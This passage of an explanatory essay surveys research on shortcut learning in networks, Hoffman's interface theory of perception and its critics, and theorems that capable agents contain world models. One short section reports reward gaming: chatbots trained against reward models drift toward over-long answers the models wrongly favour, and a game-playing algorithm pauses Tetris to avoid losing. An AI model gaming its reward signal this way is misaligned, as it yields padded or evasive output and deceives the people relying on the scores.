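Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1. A shortcut of size 10 needs a weight of only 0.1 to achieve the same margin on the ordinary examples, and the square of that weight is a hundred times smaller. The shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, but small weights on the random numbers can correct them. The weighted random numbers add up in the right direction for each exception and mostly cancel out for the other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is large enough, the random features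 numerous enough and the exceptions few enough, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

With only two features, a model has no way to memorise the exceptions, and the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make this point about a task of the same form as the worked example. This probably also explains why the linear models of Hermann and colleagues had so little bias when Puli's had so much. Hermann's data varied in only two underlying ways, so those models had no random details to memorise exceptions with.

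Puli and colleagues propose replacing log-loss with losses that rise again once a margin gets too large. A model that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut works than on those where it fails, so encouraging equal margins pushes the model toward the core feature. The new losses reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks, which suggests that log-loss is part of the cause.

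It can't be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues proved that networks are biased towards simple features under a different loss. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also cites work in which gradient-free training methods tended to find simple solutions too, perhaps because far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones.

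### When networks move on from the shortcut

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a network with a hidden layer also learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The core rule in their task depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input predicts anything alone. A third input is the shortcut. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network goes on to get nearly all of them wrong, even with as much data as it would need to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut. If exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core rule but doesn't forget the shortcut. Retraining only the last layer might then be enough to shift the network's reliance to the core rule.

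Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that a stronger shortcut can help a network learn the true rule. They trained small transformers to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, which made it useless, none of 30 two-layer networks learned the true rule. When it agreed 90 per cent of the time, 23 of the 30 learned it at some point in training. But among the simplest one-layer networks, 10 of 30 learned the true rule when the shortcut was useless, and none did when it was strong.

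Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has mastered the shortcut, the exceptions drive its training instead of the ordinary examples, as in the worked example. With the 90 per cent shortcut, they found that the exceptions pulled about 9 to 17 times as strongly as the ordinary examples. On their account, a network with enough layers can then learn the true rule. Alternatively, a strong shortcut may help because it makes one of the numbers informative, which could give training somewhere to start. Gradient descent has trouble with odd-or-even problems because a partly correct guess does no better than a coin toss, as Barak and colleagues explained. Under either explanation, balancing the training data so that the shortcut predicts nothing may not be the best way to teach the true rule, although so far this result comes from small networks and artificial puzzles.

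Which feature a network relies on also depends on the amount of training data. Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory on coloured handwritten digits, where the shape determined the label and the colour was a shortcut. With few examples, the networks relied on colour, and with more they gradually switched to shape. The theory predicted well how much data networks needed to switch features (correlation 0.976 across all settings tested).

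This is hard to reconcile with Shah's networks, which kept using a feature that was 95 per cent accurate although they had enough data to learn the perfect ones. They may have needed even more data. Or the seven-band features may have given the shortest description overall but been hard for gradient descent to reach once the simpler feature had removed most of the error. So "learners take the easiest feature that predicts" is more reliable as a claim about what networks learn first than about what they end up with.

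### Words, answers and scores

Language models can also take shortcuts. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that BERT, an influential early language model, relied on cues such as shared words when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. A model that does this will conclude from "the lawyer thanked the judge" that the judge thanked the lawyer. Geirhos and colleagues mention that BERT also did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument by using the word "not" as a cue.

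BERT is far weaker than current language models, so these results reveal little about how often current models make such mistakes. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* offers a more general reason to expect them. It argues that training a model to predict the next word gives the same gradient for a rule about correlation as for a rule about causation. This is right if the training text fits both rules equally well. But the training text of large models includes arguments, corrections and reports of experiments, and much of it should fit one rule better.

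Shortcuts are probably harder to avoid in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to the answer they preferred. The usual loss is the log-loss from the worked example, applied to the difference between the two scores. Judging whether an answer is correct may take expert knowledge, but its length is highly available, and people often prefer the longer of two answers. We should therefore expect reward models to favour long answers, and they often do, even when the extra length adds nothing.

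If people choose longer answers because those answers look more thorough, then length helps a reward model predict their choices. Length is spurious only as a guide to quality, which the developers wanted the scores to measure.

A reward model's error can get worse when developers train a chatbot to earn high scores from it. Geirhos and colleagues describe an extreme case from game playing, in which an algorithm learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose. A chatbot that learns to write longer answers may soon write ones longer than any that people compared, and the reward model then has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Training moves the chatbot's answers toward cases where the reward model's shortcut is least reliable, whereas a photo collection doesn't change in response to a classifier that relies on grass.

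## The view that selection rewards usefulness, not truth

When developers train a chatbot with a reward model, it learns to give whatever answers score well. Natural selection similarly keeps whatever traits help an animal leave offspring. Neither process directly tests whether an internal model is accurate. Some researchers conclude that evolution has given us useful perceptions that bear little resemblance to the world. Others claim only that an inaccurate model sometimes does better than an accurate one, such as when data are scarce or when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another.

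The psychologist Donald Hoffman defends the stronger view. In his interface theory of perception, physical objects are like the icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets someone open a file, although nothing in the computer's circuits is blue and rectangular, and dealing with the circuits directly would only get in the way. Mark et al. (2010) point out that an interface also needs less information, which saves time and energy. Hoffman thinks that our perceptions, even those of space and time, guide action without being veridical, meaning that they don't preserve the real structure of what they represent, such as the true order of quantities.

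One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian jewel beetle. The males look for something shiny, brown and dimpled, which used to mean a female, so they try to mate with a certain kind of beer bottle. This shortcut failed when people started leaving bottles around. Most psychologists would accept that beetles get by on such cues, but Hoffman's theory is controversial because it extends this account to human vision.

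### Eating better by seeing less

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez sets out a simple version of Hoffman's model before criticising it. A creature has to choose one of three bananas by colour, which runs from 0 (green) through yellow to 1 (black). Nutrition is highest, at 1, for a colour of 0.5 and falls on both sides. The creature receives one of four signals for each banana, rather than its exact colour, and always takes the banana with the highest-ranked signal.

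If a higher signal has to mean a riper banana, the creature gets an average nutrition of at most 0.48. It can get 0.67 if the signals follow nutrition instead. The top signal then covers colours near peak nutrition, and each of the others covers a range on both sides of the peak, so the creature can't tell an unripe banana from a rotten one.

The result depends on nutrition rising and then falling. If nutrition only rose with colour, the best signals would preserve the order of the colours. Hoffman's group argues that payoffs that rise and then fall are common, because living things must keep their internal conditions within narrow limits. Too little or too much water, salt or oxygen kills an animal.

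### The theorem and the three foods

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, try to prove a general result of this kind. They compare two strategies for choosing between things that an animal knows only through sensory signals. "Truth" works out the most probable state of the world behind each signal, looks up the fitness of that state, and picks the signal with the best result. "Fitness-only" considers every state that could lie behind a signal and calculates the expected fitness

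*F*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*w*) · *P*(*w* | *x*)

where *f*(*w*) is the fitness the animal gains from state *w*, and *P*(*w* | *x*) is the probability of that state given signal *x*. It then picks the signal with the highest *F*.

Their example has three foods and two signals. Food B gives off signal 1 three quarters of the time and signal 2 the rest of the time, while foods A and C do the reverse. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of each food behind each signal:

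| Food | Fitness | How common | Chance given signal 1 | Chance given signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Truth takes signal 1 to mean food B, worth 4, and signal 2 to mean food C, worth 3. It therefore chooses signal 1. But the expected fitness of the two signals is

signal 1: (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5

signal 2: (1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3)/5 = 6.6

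so Fitness-only chooses signal 2 and does better. If animals with these strategies competed for the same foods, Fitness-only would eventually drive Truth to extinction.

The theorem generalises this to any number of signals, which Prakash and colleagues write as |*X*|. Across all possible fitness functions and all possible prior probabilities, they put the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth at no less than

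(|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1)

Fitness-only picks the signal with the highest expected fitness, so Truth can at best match it, and does so only when both strategies pick the same signal. To calculate how often that happens with *n* signals, Prakash and colleagues divide the *n* ways of agreeing by *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of ways to pair up signals. This gives 2/(*n* − 1). Subtracting it from 1 gives the lower bound on the probability that Fitness-only beats Truth, which is one half for five signals and 98 per cent for 101.

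### What Truth throws away

In the food example, Truth has all the information that Fitness-only has, including the correct probability and fitness of each of the three foods. Truth then considers only the most probable food, and so ignores a one-in-five chance of a food worth 20. Someone who refuses fire insurance because the house probably won't burn down makes the same mistake, which doesn't come from caring too much about truth.

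A third strategy, the one decision theory standardly recommends, keeps the probabilities of all three foods and weights them by fitness when it has to choose. It represents the world more fully than Truth does, and it always makes the same choices as Fitness-only because the calculation is the same. The theorem therefore shows that discarding information lowers fitness, but not that representing the world does.

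Prakash and colleagues define Truth as they do because vision scientists often model perception as a search for the most probable scene. The theorem shows that an animal that acted on that scene alone would sometimes choose badly. But Prakash and colleagues also conclude that perception doesn't make inferences about the objective world at all. The example can't support this, since Fitness-only needs the true probabilities of real foods to arrive at 6.6.

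A defender could reply that a Fitness-only animal doesn't have to calculate anything, because evolution could give it a liking for signal 2. Such an animal has no model of the foods, needs few resources, and does as well as the third strategy, but only as long as nothing changes. Suppose the value of food A drops from 20 to 2, perhaps because the animal has had enough of some nutrient. Signal 1 is now worth about 3.6 and signal 2 only 3.0. An animal that represents the foods can switch to signal 1 as soon as it registers the new value of A, while one with a built-in liking will keep choosing signal 2 until experience or evolution corrects it.

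Prakash and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers changing payoffs because it applies separately at every moment. But the proof assumes that both strategies always know the current fitness function, so it leaves out the work of discovering it. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, account for change and argue that, up to a point, an animal gains fitness by picking up information about its environment that seems useless at the time.

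The theorem is also less relevant to interface theory than it looks, because it compares two strategies for using the same sensory signals. The banana model is more relevant to whether the senses themselves should preserve the order of things in the world.

### Counting the ways to agree

The counting step in the proof is wrong. The figure *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of *different* signals, which leaves out the cases in which both strategies pick the same signal, so dividing *n* by it doesn't give a probability. With two signals, as in the food example, the supposed probability of agreement is 2 and the bound is −1.

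If the two strategies picked signals independently and at random, they would agree 1/*n* of the time, which is still rare for large *n*, so this repair alone wouldn't help Truth. But the choices are not independent, since both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. If only one state of the world can produce each signal, the strategies always agree, however many signals there are. More realistically, each signal might cover a range of similar states with similar payoffs. The most probable state then represents the others well, and any disadvantage to Truth shrinks as the signals get finer. Prakash and colleagues get a different result because they allow almost any fitness function, including ones that jump wildly between neighbouring states.

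In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) rely on counting more directly. They prove that the fraction of all possible payoff functions that preserve a given structure in the world, such as the order of quantities, goes to zero as the numbers of states and payoff values grow. For example, ten amounts of a resource and ten possible payoffs allow ten billion payoff functions, but the payoff never falls as the amount rises in only 92,378 of them. They conclude that selection almost surely makes our perceptions of such structures inaccurate.

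But this way of counting would rule out nearly every orderly relationship. Functions with a single peak, like the one for bananas, make up less than 0.3 per cent of the ten billion. In a typical function, knowing what 50 grams of salt does to an animal would not help predict the effect of 51 grams. Real payoffs depend on chemistry and on how bodies work, where small changes usually have small effects. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* answers that anyone who prefers a different weighting must derive it from the logic of natural selection, which it presents as impossible. This misplaces the burden of proof, since giving every function equal weight is also an assumption. The observation about water and salt is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on the counting.

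### Knowing which way to go

The vision scientist Barton Anderson thinks payoffs that rise and then fall as a quantity increases are a reason to expect veridical perception. As Dalla Riva summarises the objection in *Between Interface and Truth*, an animal that perceives only payoffs can tell that its salt level is wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low. Hoffman's group replied that the animal can try something and continue if things improve. This would work, but an animal that perceives the amount of salt doesn't need this trial and error.

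Anderson suggests separating what an animal perceives from what it prefers, which greatly changes the results of the banana model. The creature with ordered signals did badly mostly because it had to take the highest-ranked one. If it sees four equal bands of colour in their true order but prefers the middle two, it averages 0.60 with the same payoffs. The interface still does better, averaging 0.67, but the gap is about a third of what it was.

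Martínez shows that the result can reverse when an animal has to combine two sources of information. Some bark beetles choose trees by both smell and bark colour. In a model loosely based on them, the best strength of smell is low (0.2) if the bark is dark and high (0.8) if it is light. As before, the beetle perceives smell through four signals, but it also knows the bark colour. It chooses the lowest signal when the bark is dark and the highest when it is light. With signals that preserve the order of smells, it averages 0.66. The best interface averages 0.44, because a signal that marks both good ranges as "good" leads the beetle to trees with the wrong smell for their bark. The ordered signals do better whenever the two best smell strengths are more than about one standard deviation apart.

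This is a counterexample to the claim that accurate perception survives only when payoffs rise steadily with the true quantity. It covers only one quantity and two situations, and the signals preserve only the order of smells. But animals often have to combine one cue with another, or with their own hunger or memory, so such cases are probably not rare.

### Replies from Hoffman's side

In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Singh and Prakash answer several other critics of the theory. The psychologist John Hummel had objected that nobody believes in the kind of veridical perception the theory attacks. Singh and Prakash quote vision scientists who do seem to believe in it, including one who compares perception without veridicality to "physics without the conservation laws". They also say that their simulations tested every possible definition of veridical perception, and that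 none could compete with an interface well tuned to fitness. The quotations are a fair reply to Hummel, but the claim about the simulations is hard to accept after Martínez's counterexample.

Hummel also predicted that a veridical animal would win if the best amount of a resource changed from 50 today to 75 tomorrow. Singh and Prakash reply that an interface could in principle adapt just as fast. That depends on the interface. An animal whose interface gives the same signal for 25 and 75 can't start to prefer 75 until its signals change, whereas an animal that perceives the amounts in order only has to change its preference.

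Another critic pointed out that animals use their senses for many tasks. Singh and Prakash suggest that animals evolve one representation for each group of tasks with similar payoffs. Dalla Riva regards the theorem as a special case in which there is only one task. Simulations with many goals have favoured more accurate perception.

Finally, Singh and Prakash argue that interface theory can be refuted because it makes predictions about physics and the brain. It implies that an electron has no definite position or spin when nobody observes it, and they cite experiments on entangled particles as support. But standard quantum mechanics predicted the results of those experiments without assumptions about how perception evolved, so the results give little reason to believe interface theory in particular. The results are also consistent with theories in which particles always have definite positions,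 provided that distant particles can influence one another.

The theory also implies that neurons cause none of our behaviour. Stimulating the part of the brain that controls movement can make a finger twitch, which seems to refute this. Singh and Prakash would say that neurons are themselves icons and that the usual causal reading of such experiments is too simple. That makes it hard to see what result they would count against the theory.

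The argument may also undermine itself. It relies on natural selection, and our evidence for natural selection comes from fossils, bodies and genes, which the theory treats as icons. Prakash and colleagues need only an abstract version of Darwinism, in which variants that copy themselves more successfully take over. That principle can be stated without referring to fossils, bodies or genes, but without that evidence we would have much less reason to think that it explains human eyes.

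### When a biased guess is better

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton defend the more moderate claim that a simple rule which ignores some information can predict better than a more flexible method, even if the extra information takes no effort to gather or use. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it varies from one sample to another). A biased rule can therefore have a lower expected error if it reduces the variance by enough.

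Suppose someone wants to estimate an average whose true value is 1, from observations with a variance of 9. The obvious method is to take the mean of the sample, which has no bias and a variance of 9/*n* for *n* observations. A cruder method is to halve that mean. The result is 0.5 on average, so its squared bias is 0.25, but halving an estimate divides its variance by four. The expected squared errors are

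sample mean: 9/*n*

half the sample mean: 0.25 + 9/(4*n*)

With 4 observations, the sample mean has an error of 2.25 and the halved mean only 0.81. With 100 observations, the errors are 0.09 and 0.27, so the sample mean is better. The two methods are equally good at 27 observations. More data reduces the variance of both, but not the bias of the halved mean.

The halving rule helps only because the true value is close to zero compared with the noise. If the true value were 10, the halved estimate would have an error of about 25.6 with 4 observations, more than ten times that of the sample mean. A bias therefore helps only if it suits the environment. Selection could produce such a bias, since lineages with unsuitable biases would have made worse predictions.

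Gigerenzer and Brighton's main evidence comes from a rule called take-the-best. Someone using it to judge which of two cities is larger, for example, checks clues in order of reliability and decides by the first one that distinguishes the cities. They discuss a comparison across 20 real data sets in which this rule correctly predicted about 71 per cent of new cases. Multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, correctly predicted about 68 per cent, although it had fitted the known cases slightly better.

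These results suggest that simple rules are sensible for a learner with little data, but they don't show that the learner benefits from believing something false. Someone can halve an estimate because they know that values near zero are common, as the observer in the noisy Newton model does when correcting the apparent speed of a block. The argument also doesn't apply to errors that persist despite plenty of data. People see thousands of balls roll in straight lines, so a shortage of examples probably isn't why they still expect a ball to curve.

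### Acting as if

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but one that stays silent during a fire can be fatal, so a good alarm gives many false warnings. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle apply this idea to the mind in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). According to their error management theory, if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful to our ancestors than its opposite, selection should have biased us toward the less harmful one.

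Suppose a walker sees something on the path that has a 5 per cent chance of being a snake. Jumping back takes some effort, and a bite would be 100 times as bad as that effort. Jumping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 per cent, so the walker should jump, even though 19 out of 20 such jumps will be unnecessary. The walker can do this while knowing that the thing is probably a stick, though an onlooker might think that the walker sees snakes everywhere.

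The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett stress the difference between biased action and false belief in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). When one kind of error does more harm than another, selection favours biased action, but an animal can act in a biased way on accurate beliefs. Fitness-only does this in the food example, where it picks signal 2 largely because of food A, though food C is three times as likely. To show that selection favoured a false *belief*, we would need evidence that people get the probabilities wrong, and a reason why a cautious policy with accurate beliefs wouldn't have worked as well.

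Singh and Prakash mention a possible case, the finding by Carin Perilloux and colleagues that some men overestimate women's sexual interest in them, particularly men who prefer short-term relationships, while women underestimate men's interest. This looks like an error in what people believe, not only in how they act. But a man who judged his chances correctly could still decide to try, so it is unclear why selection would need to distort his judgement. Evolution might produce a distorted belief more easily than a separate rule for each risk, or the belief might make a person more persistent or more convincing. McKay and Dennett thought that people's mildly inflated views of their own abilities and prospects were the best candidates for beliefs that are useful because they are false. Even if they are right, a false belief about how a ball moves offers no similar benefit.

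### A wheel that got faster

Selection can also improve what people make without improving their beliefs about it. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*. They gave students a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked them to position the weights so that the wheel would roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

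The wheel rolls faster if the weights are close to the hub, because less of the energy goes into spinning it. It also starts faster if the weights are initially unbalanced in a way that helps it turn. To measure understanding, the researchers showed the students pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. The wheels improved considerably along the chains, but the students at the end understood them no better than those at the beginning.

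In a second set of chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. The researchers detected no difference from the first set in how fast the wheels improved. Most of the theories dealt with only one of the two factors. Students who inherited such a partly correct theory tended to try arrangements that fitted it, so they learned more about that factor and less about the other.

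The experiment may have missed some understanding, because a person can have a feel for a wheel that doesn't help them compare wheels on paper. Five attempts also leave little time to learn. But the way the chains worked explains how performance could improve without understanding. Each student could see how fast the arrangements went on the track, keep the faster one, and make a small change, but got no such feedback on their theory. A student who thought that only the distance from the hub mattered could inherit a well-balanced compromise, improve it slightly, and pass it on with the same mistaken explanation.

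## The view that varied demands push models toward truth

The students could improve their wheel with a wrong theory, but the theory might have hindered them more if they had needed wheels for several tracks and purposes. A false model can work for one task when that task doesn't depend on what the model gets wrong. Some researchers therefore expect a learner that has to use one model for many different tasks to end up with a roughly true one, even though selection rewards only success.

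### A frog with two uses for water

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. If the frog did nothing else with water, it would do best with one sensation for good water and another for bad, whether the bad water was fresh or very salty. This would be an interface of the kind Hoffman describes. But suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water. A frog that can't tell fresh water from very salty water will often look for food in the wrong pool. If its senses only pick out the freshest pools, it will eat well but won't be able to tell which pools are safe for its eggs. A frog that perceives how salty the water is can choose the right pools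 for both feeding and laying eggs.

The argument assumes that the frog's sensations stay the same when its goals change. Otherwise it could have one interface for laying eggs and another for eating. Berke and colleagues think that human perception is inflexible in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments seemed to show that people's circumstances change what they see, such as one in which people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. But the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack, so the earlier results probably came from people guessing the experiment's purpose. Psychologists still disagree about whether perception is inflexible, and Berke and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on it. They do allow actions to change with goals, so the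 frog can approach fresh water when hungry and avoid it when it has eggs to lay.

Berke and colleagues tested the argument by simulating evolution. A resource came in 11 amounts, and each simulated animal saw every amount as either red or green. They called an animal's perception veridical if it preserved the order of the amounts, so that every amount seen as one color was smaller than every amount seen as the other. For each task, a payoff function set the value of each amount. They excluded functions that only rose or only fell, because an interface for such a task would be veridical anyway.

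Each population started with 1,000 animals whose colour perception was assigned at random, so only about 1 per cent had veridical perception. In each generation, the animals made 100 choices. For each choice, an animal knew which payoff function applied, worked out whether red or green things were worth more on average, and took one of the more valuable colour. Animals that earned more tended to leave more offspring, which inherited their colour perception with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions and checked whether the most common kind of perception after 1,500 generations was veridical.

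With one payoff function, veridical perception dominated in 8 per cent of the runs, much as in earlier simulations by Hoffman's group. It dominated in 12 per cent with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Selection worked in the same way and for the same time in every run, so the difference came from the payoff functions.

Veridical perception may not require hundreds of tasks if the tasks differ enough. In their first simulations, Berke and colleagues drew the payoff functions at random, so many were alike. In a second set, each population had only two tasks. Veridical perception dominated in every run when the two payoff functions overlapped by about 10 per cent, in 91 per cent of runs when they overlapped by about half, and in only 10 per cent of runs when they were nearly identical.

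The result for two very different tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. Payoff functions that hardly overlap usually peak toward opposite ends of the scale, so one dividing line in the middle suits both. The animal can take small amounts for one task and large amounts for the other. But a payoff function that peaks near one end may favour a single dividing line even without a second task, which is how veridical perception came to dominate in 8 per cent of the runs with one task. The runs with 2,000 random tasks are better evidence because their payoff functions peaked all over the scale.

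The perception counted as "veridical" here is also very coarse. In the runs with 2,000 tasks, 82 per cent of the animals at the end split the scale with a single line near the middle, leaving five amounts on one side and six on the other. A frog with such perception could find fresh water, but it couldn't pick out the slightly salty pools, which lie on both sides of the line. The simulations therefore suggest that varied tasks favour perceiving amounts in the right order, but they allowed only two sensations, so they can't show whether varied tasks also favour perceiving more detail.

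Berke and colleagues accept two further limits. Similar amounts must have similar payoffs, because otherwise perceiving the amounts would be pointless. Also, if an animal can perceive more dimensions than it has tasks, it could give each task its own dimension and keep a separate interface for each. They suggest Hoffman's theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle that wants only one thing from its ball of dung.

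### One goal in many environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related result about artificial agents. Their agent has only one goal, but its environment keeps changing. They describe the environment as a causal network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each effect given its causes. The agent observes part of the environment and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't alter the environment. Its regret is how much less value it can expect from its decision than from the best possible one.

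The theorem requires the agent to have low regret after a large set of changes to the environment. These include forcing any variable to take some value, shifting its value, and doing either with some probability. The agent may know which change has happened, but it can't practise in the new environment. The best decision must also depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent always decides perfectly, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole causal network behind the outcome it is scored on, including variables it never observes. The only exceptions are environments with very finely balanced probabilities.

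The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that treating someone who has a disease gains 3 units, treating a healthy person loses 2, and leaving anyone untreated gains nothing. Treatment is then worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 40 per cent. We want to find out how common the disease is, using only the decisions of a perfect doctor who can't examine the patients. We ask what the doctor would do on imaginary wards where someone has infected a random share *q* of the patients. If the disease normally affects a share *p*, the share of patients who have it on such a ward is

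*q* + (1 − *q*) · *p*

Suppose the doctor starts treating when *q* reaches 0.25. The share with the disease must be 0.4 at that point, so *p* is 0.2. Next we ask about wards where all the patients have also breathed in some chemical. If the doctor now starts treating at *q* = 0.1, the disease must affect a third of people exposed to the chemical, which means the chemical helps to cause it. We could then ask about the causes of exposure. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that an agent that reliably controls an outcome has to take account of the outcome's causes, then of the causes of those causes, and so on.

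Real doctors make mistakes, and we can expect most of them near the switching point, where the two options are worth almost the same. Suppose we know only that the doctor switches at *q* = 0.25 and that their regret is never more than 0.2 units. The share with the disease at that point could then be between 36 and 44 per cent, which puts *p* between about 0.15 and 0.25. Halving the regret would halve this range. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, errors in the reconstructed model generally grow in proportion to it, although weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a nearly correct causal model can make decisions with correspondingly low regret.

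A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because it fails when the cow is on a beach. To meet the condition, a classifier would have to cope with changes to every variable that matters, which is far more than any ordinary test requires. An agent that copes with fewer changes needs to know less. The theorem also doesn't imply that training in many environments will produce a causal model. If the training data fit several causal networks equally well, as they sometimes do, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all the changes.

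### Many goals in one environment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently without building a model, by reacting to what it senses. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues argue that this approach can't work for an agent with many long-term goals.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and always sees which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of *n* things to achieve, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, so δ measures its regret. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads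 to some other state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices alone, and prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and a perfect agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. The same bound applies at depth 1,001 to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model even if it usually fails.

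The proof again uses a switch between two options. For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens with the same fixed probability on each push and then swings shut. We tell the robot to push the door ten times and succeed in one of two ways. It can flash a green light first and then open the door more than *r* times, or flash a red light first and then open it at most *r* times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its choice of light is a bet on the number of openings. As we raise *r* from 0 to 10, a perfect robot will switch from green to red. If it first chooses red at *r* = 7, the probability that a push opens the door must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

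Short-sighted agents don't need such a model. If every goal ends with the agent's next action, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from the behavior of even a perfect agent of this kind. A far-sighted but imperfect agent can also be badly wrong about rare events. An agent that handles many goals in one environment needn't know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, though it would need to know this to cope if the environment changed.

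The word "model" has a weaker meaning here than in the Othello experiments, where researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. They say this doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan.

They also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that an accurate model could be recovered from it. Yet the recovered models had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the agent being competent at every goal, at least in small environments.

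### Can any agent be that general?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that the competence the theorem requires is realistic. They consider agents that choose actions based only on their goal and current state. They prove that if such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it fails more often. The earlier theorem still holds, because it covers goals only up to a fixed depth, but its guarantee can't extend to goals of every depth.

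Lu and colleagues therefore look at each step separately. An agent that handles goals depending on one transition must have an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. Someone shopping online needs to know what the checkout button does, but can be completely mistaken about pages they never visit. For small failure rates, the error in each estimate scales roughly as 1/*n* plus a term proportional to δ. So an agent can model some parts of its environment accurately and the rest falsely, and it may keep succeeding until a plan takes it into a part it has wrong.

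*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state. Strangely, the extended theorem applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, which would seem to make learning about the environment impossible. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

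Cifuentes also points out that the agent can do perfectly on these goals by moving at random after its first action, because it has unlimited time. It needs its knowledge only for the first choice, as the robot does for the choice of light. The goals are rather like an exam on the probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent needs to know the probabilities to pass. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would force an agent to learn as much. That is plausible, but their proof covers only goals of this kind. Cifuentes warns that the extended theorem might be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

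*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret on average instead of competence on every goal, and shows more precisely how an agent's model depends on the tasks used to test it. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the way out is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that doesn't remember how it got there must make the same choice in both, so an agent that does well in both must have a memory that distinguishes them. But if no task depends on the difference, the agent can do well without remembering it.

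The kind of test matters as well, because a false model can survive any number of tests if they are all of the same kind. Say an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening and an agent's model puts it at 60 per cent. If the agent only has to bet on whether the event will happen, it will bet correctly every time. A choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with, say, a 75 per cent chance of winning would expose the error, because the agent would wrongly choose the lottery. Nayebi proves that we can't generally recover an agent's probabilities from simple bets, even if it makes them perfectly, but that we can recover them from comparisons with a range of lotteries.

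### Do capable networks come to agree?

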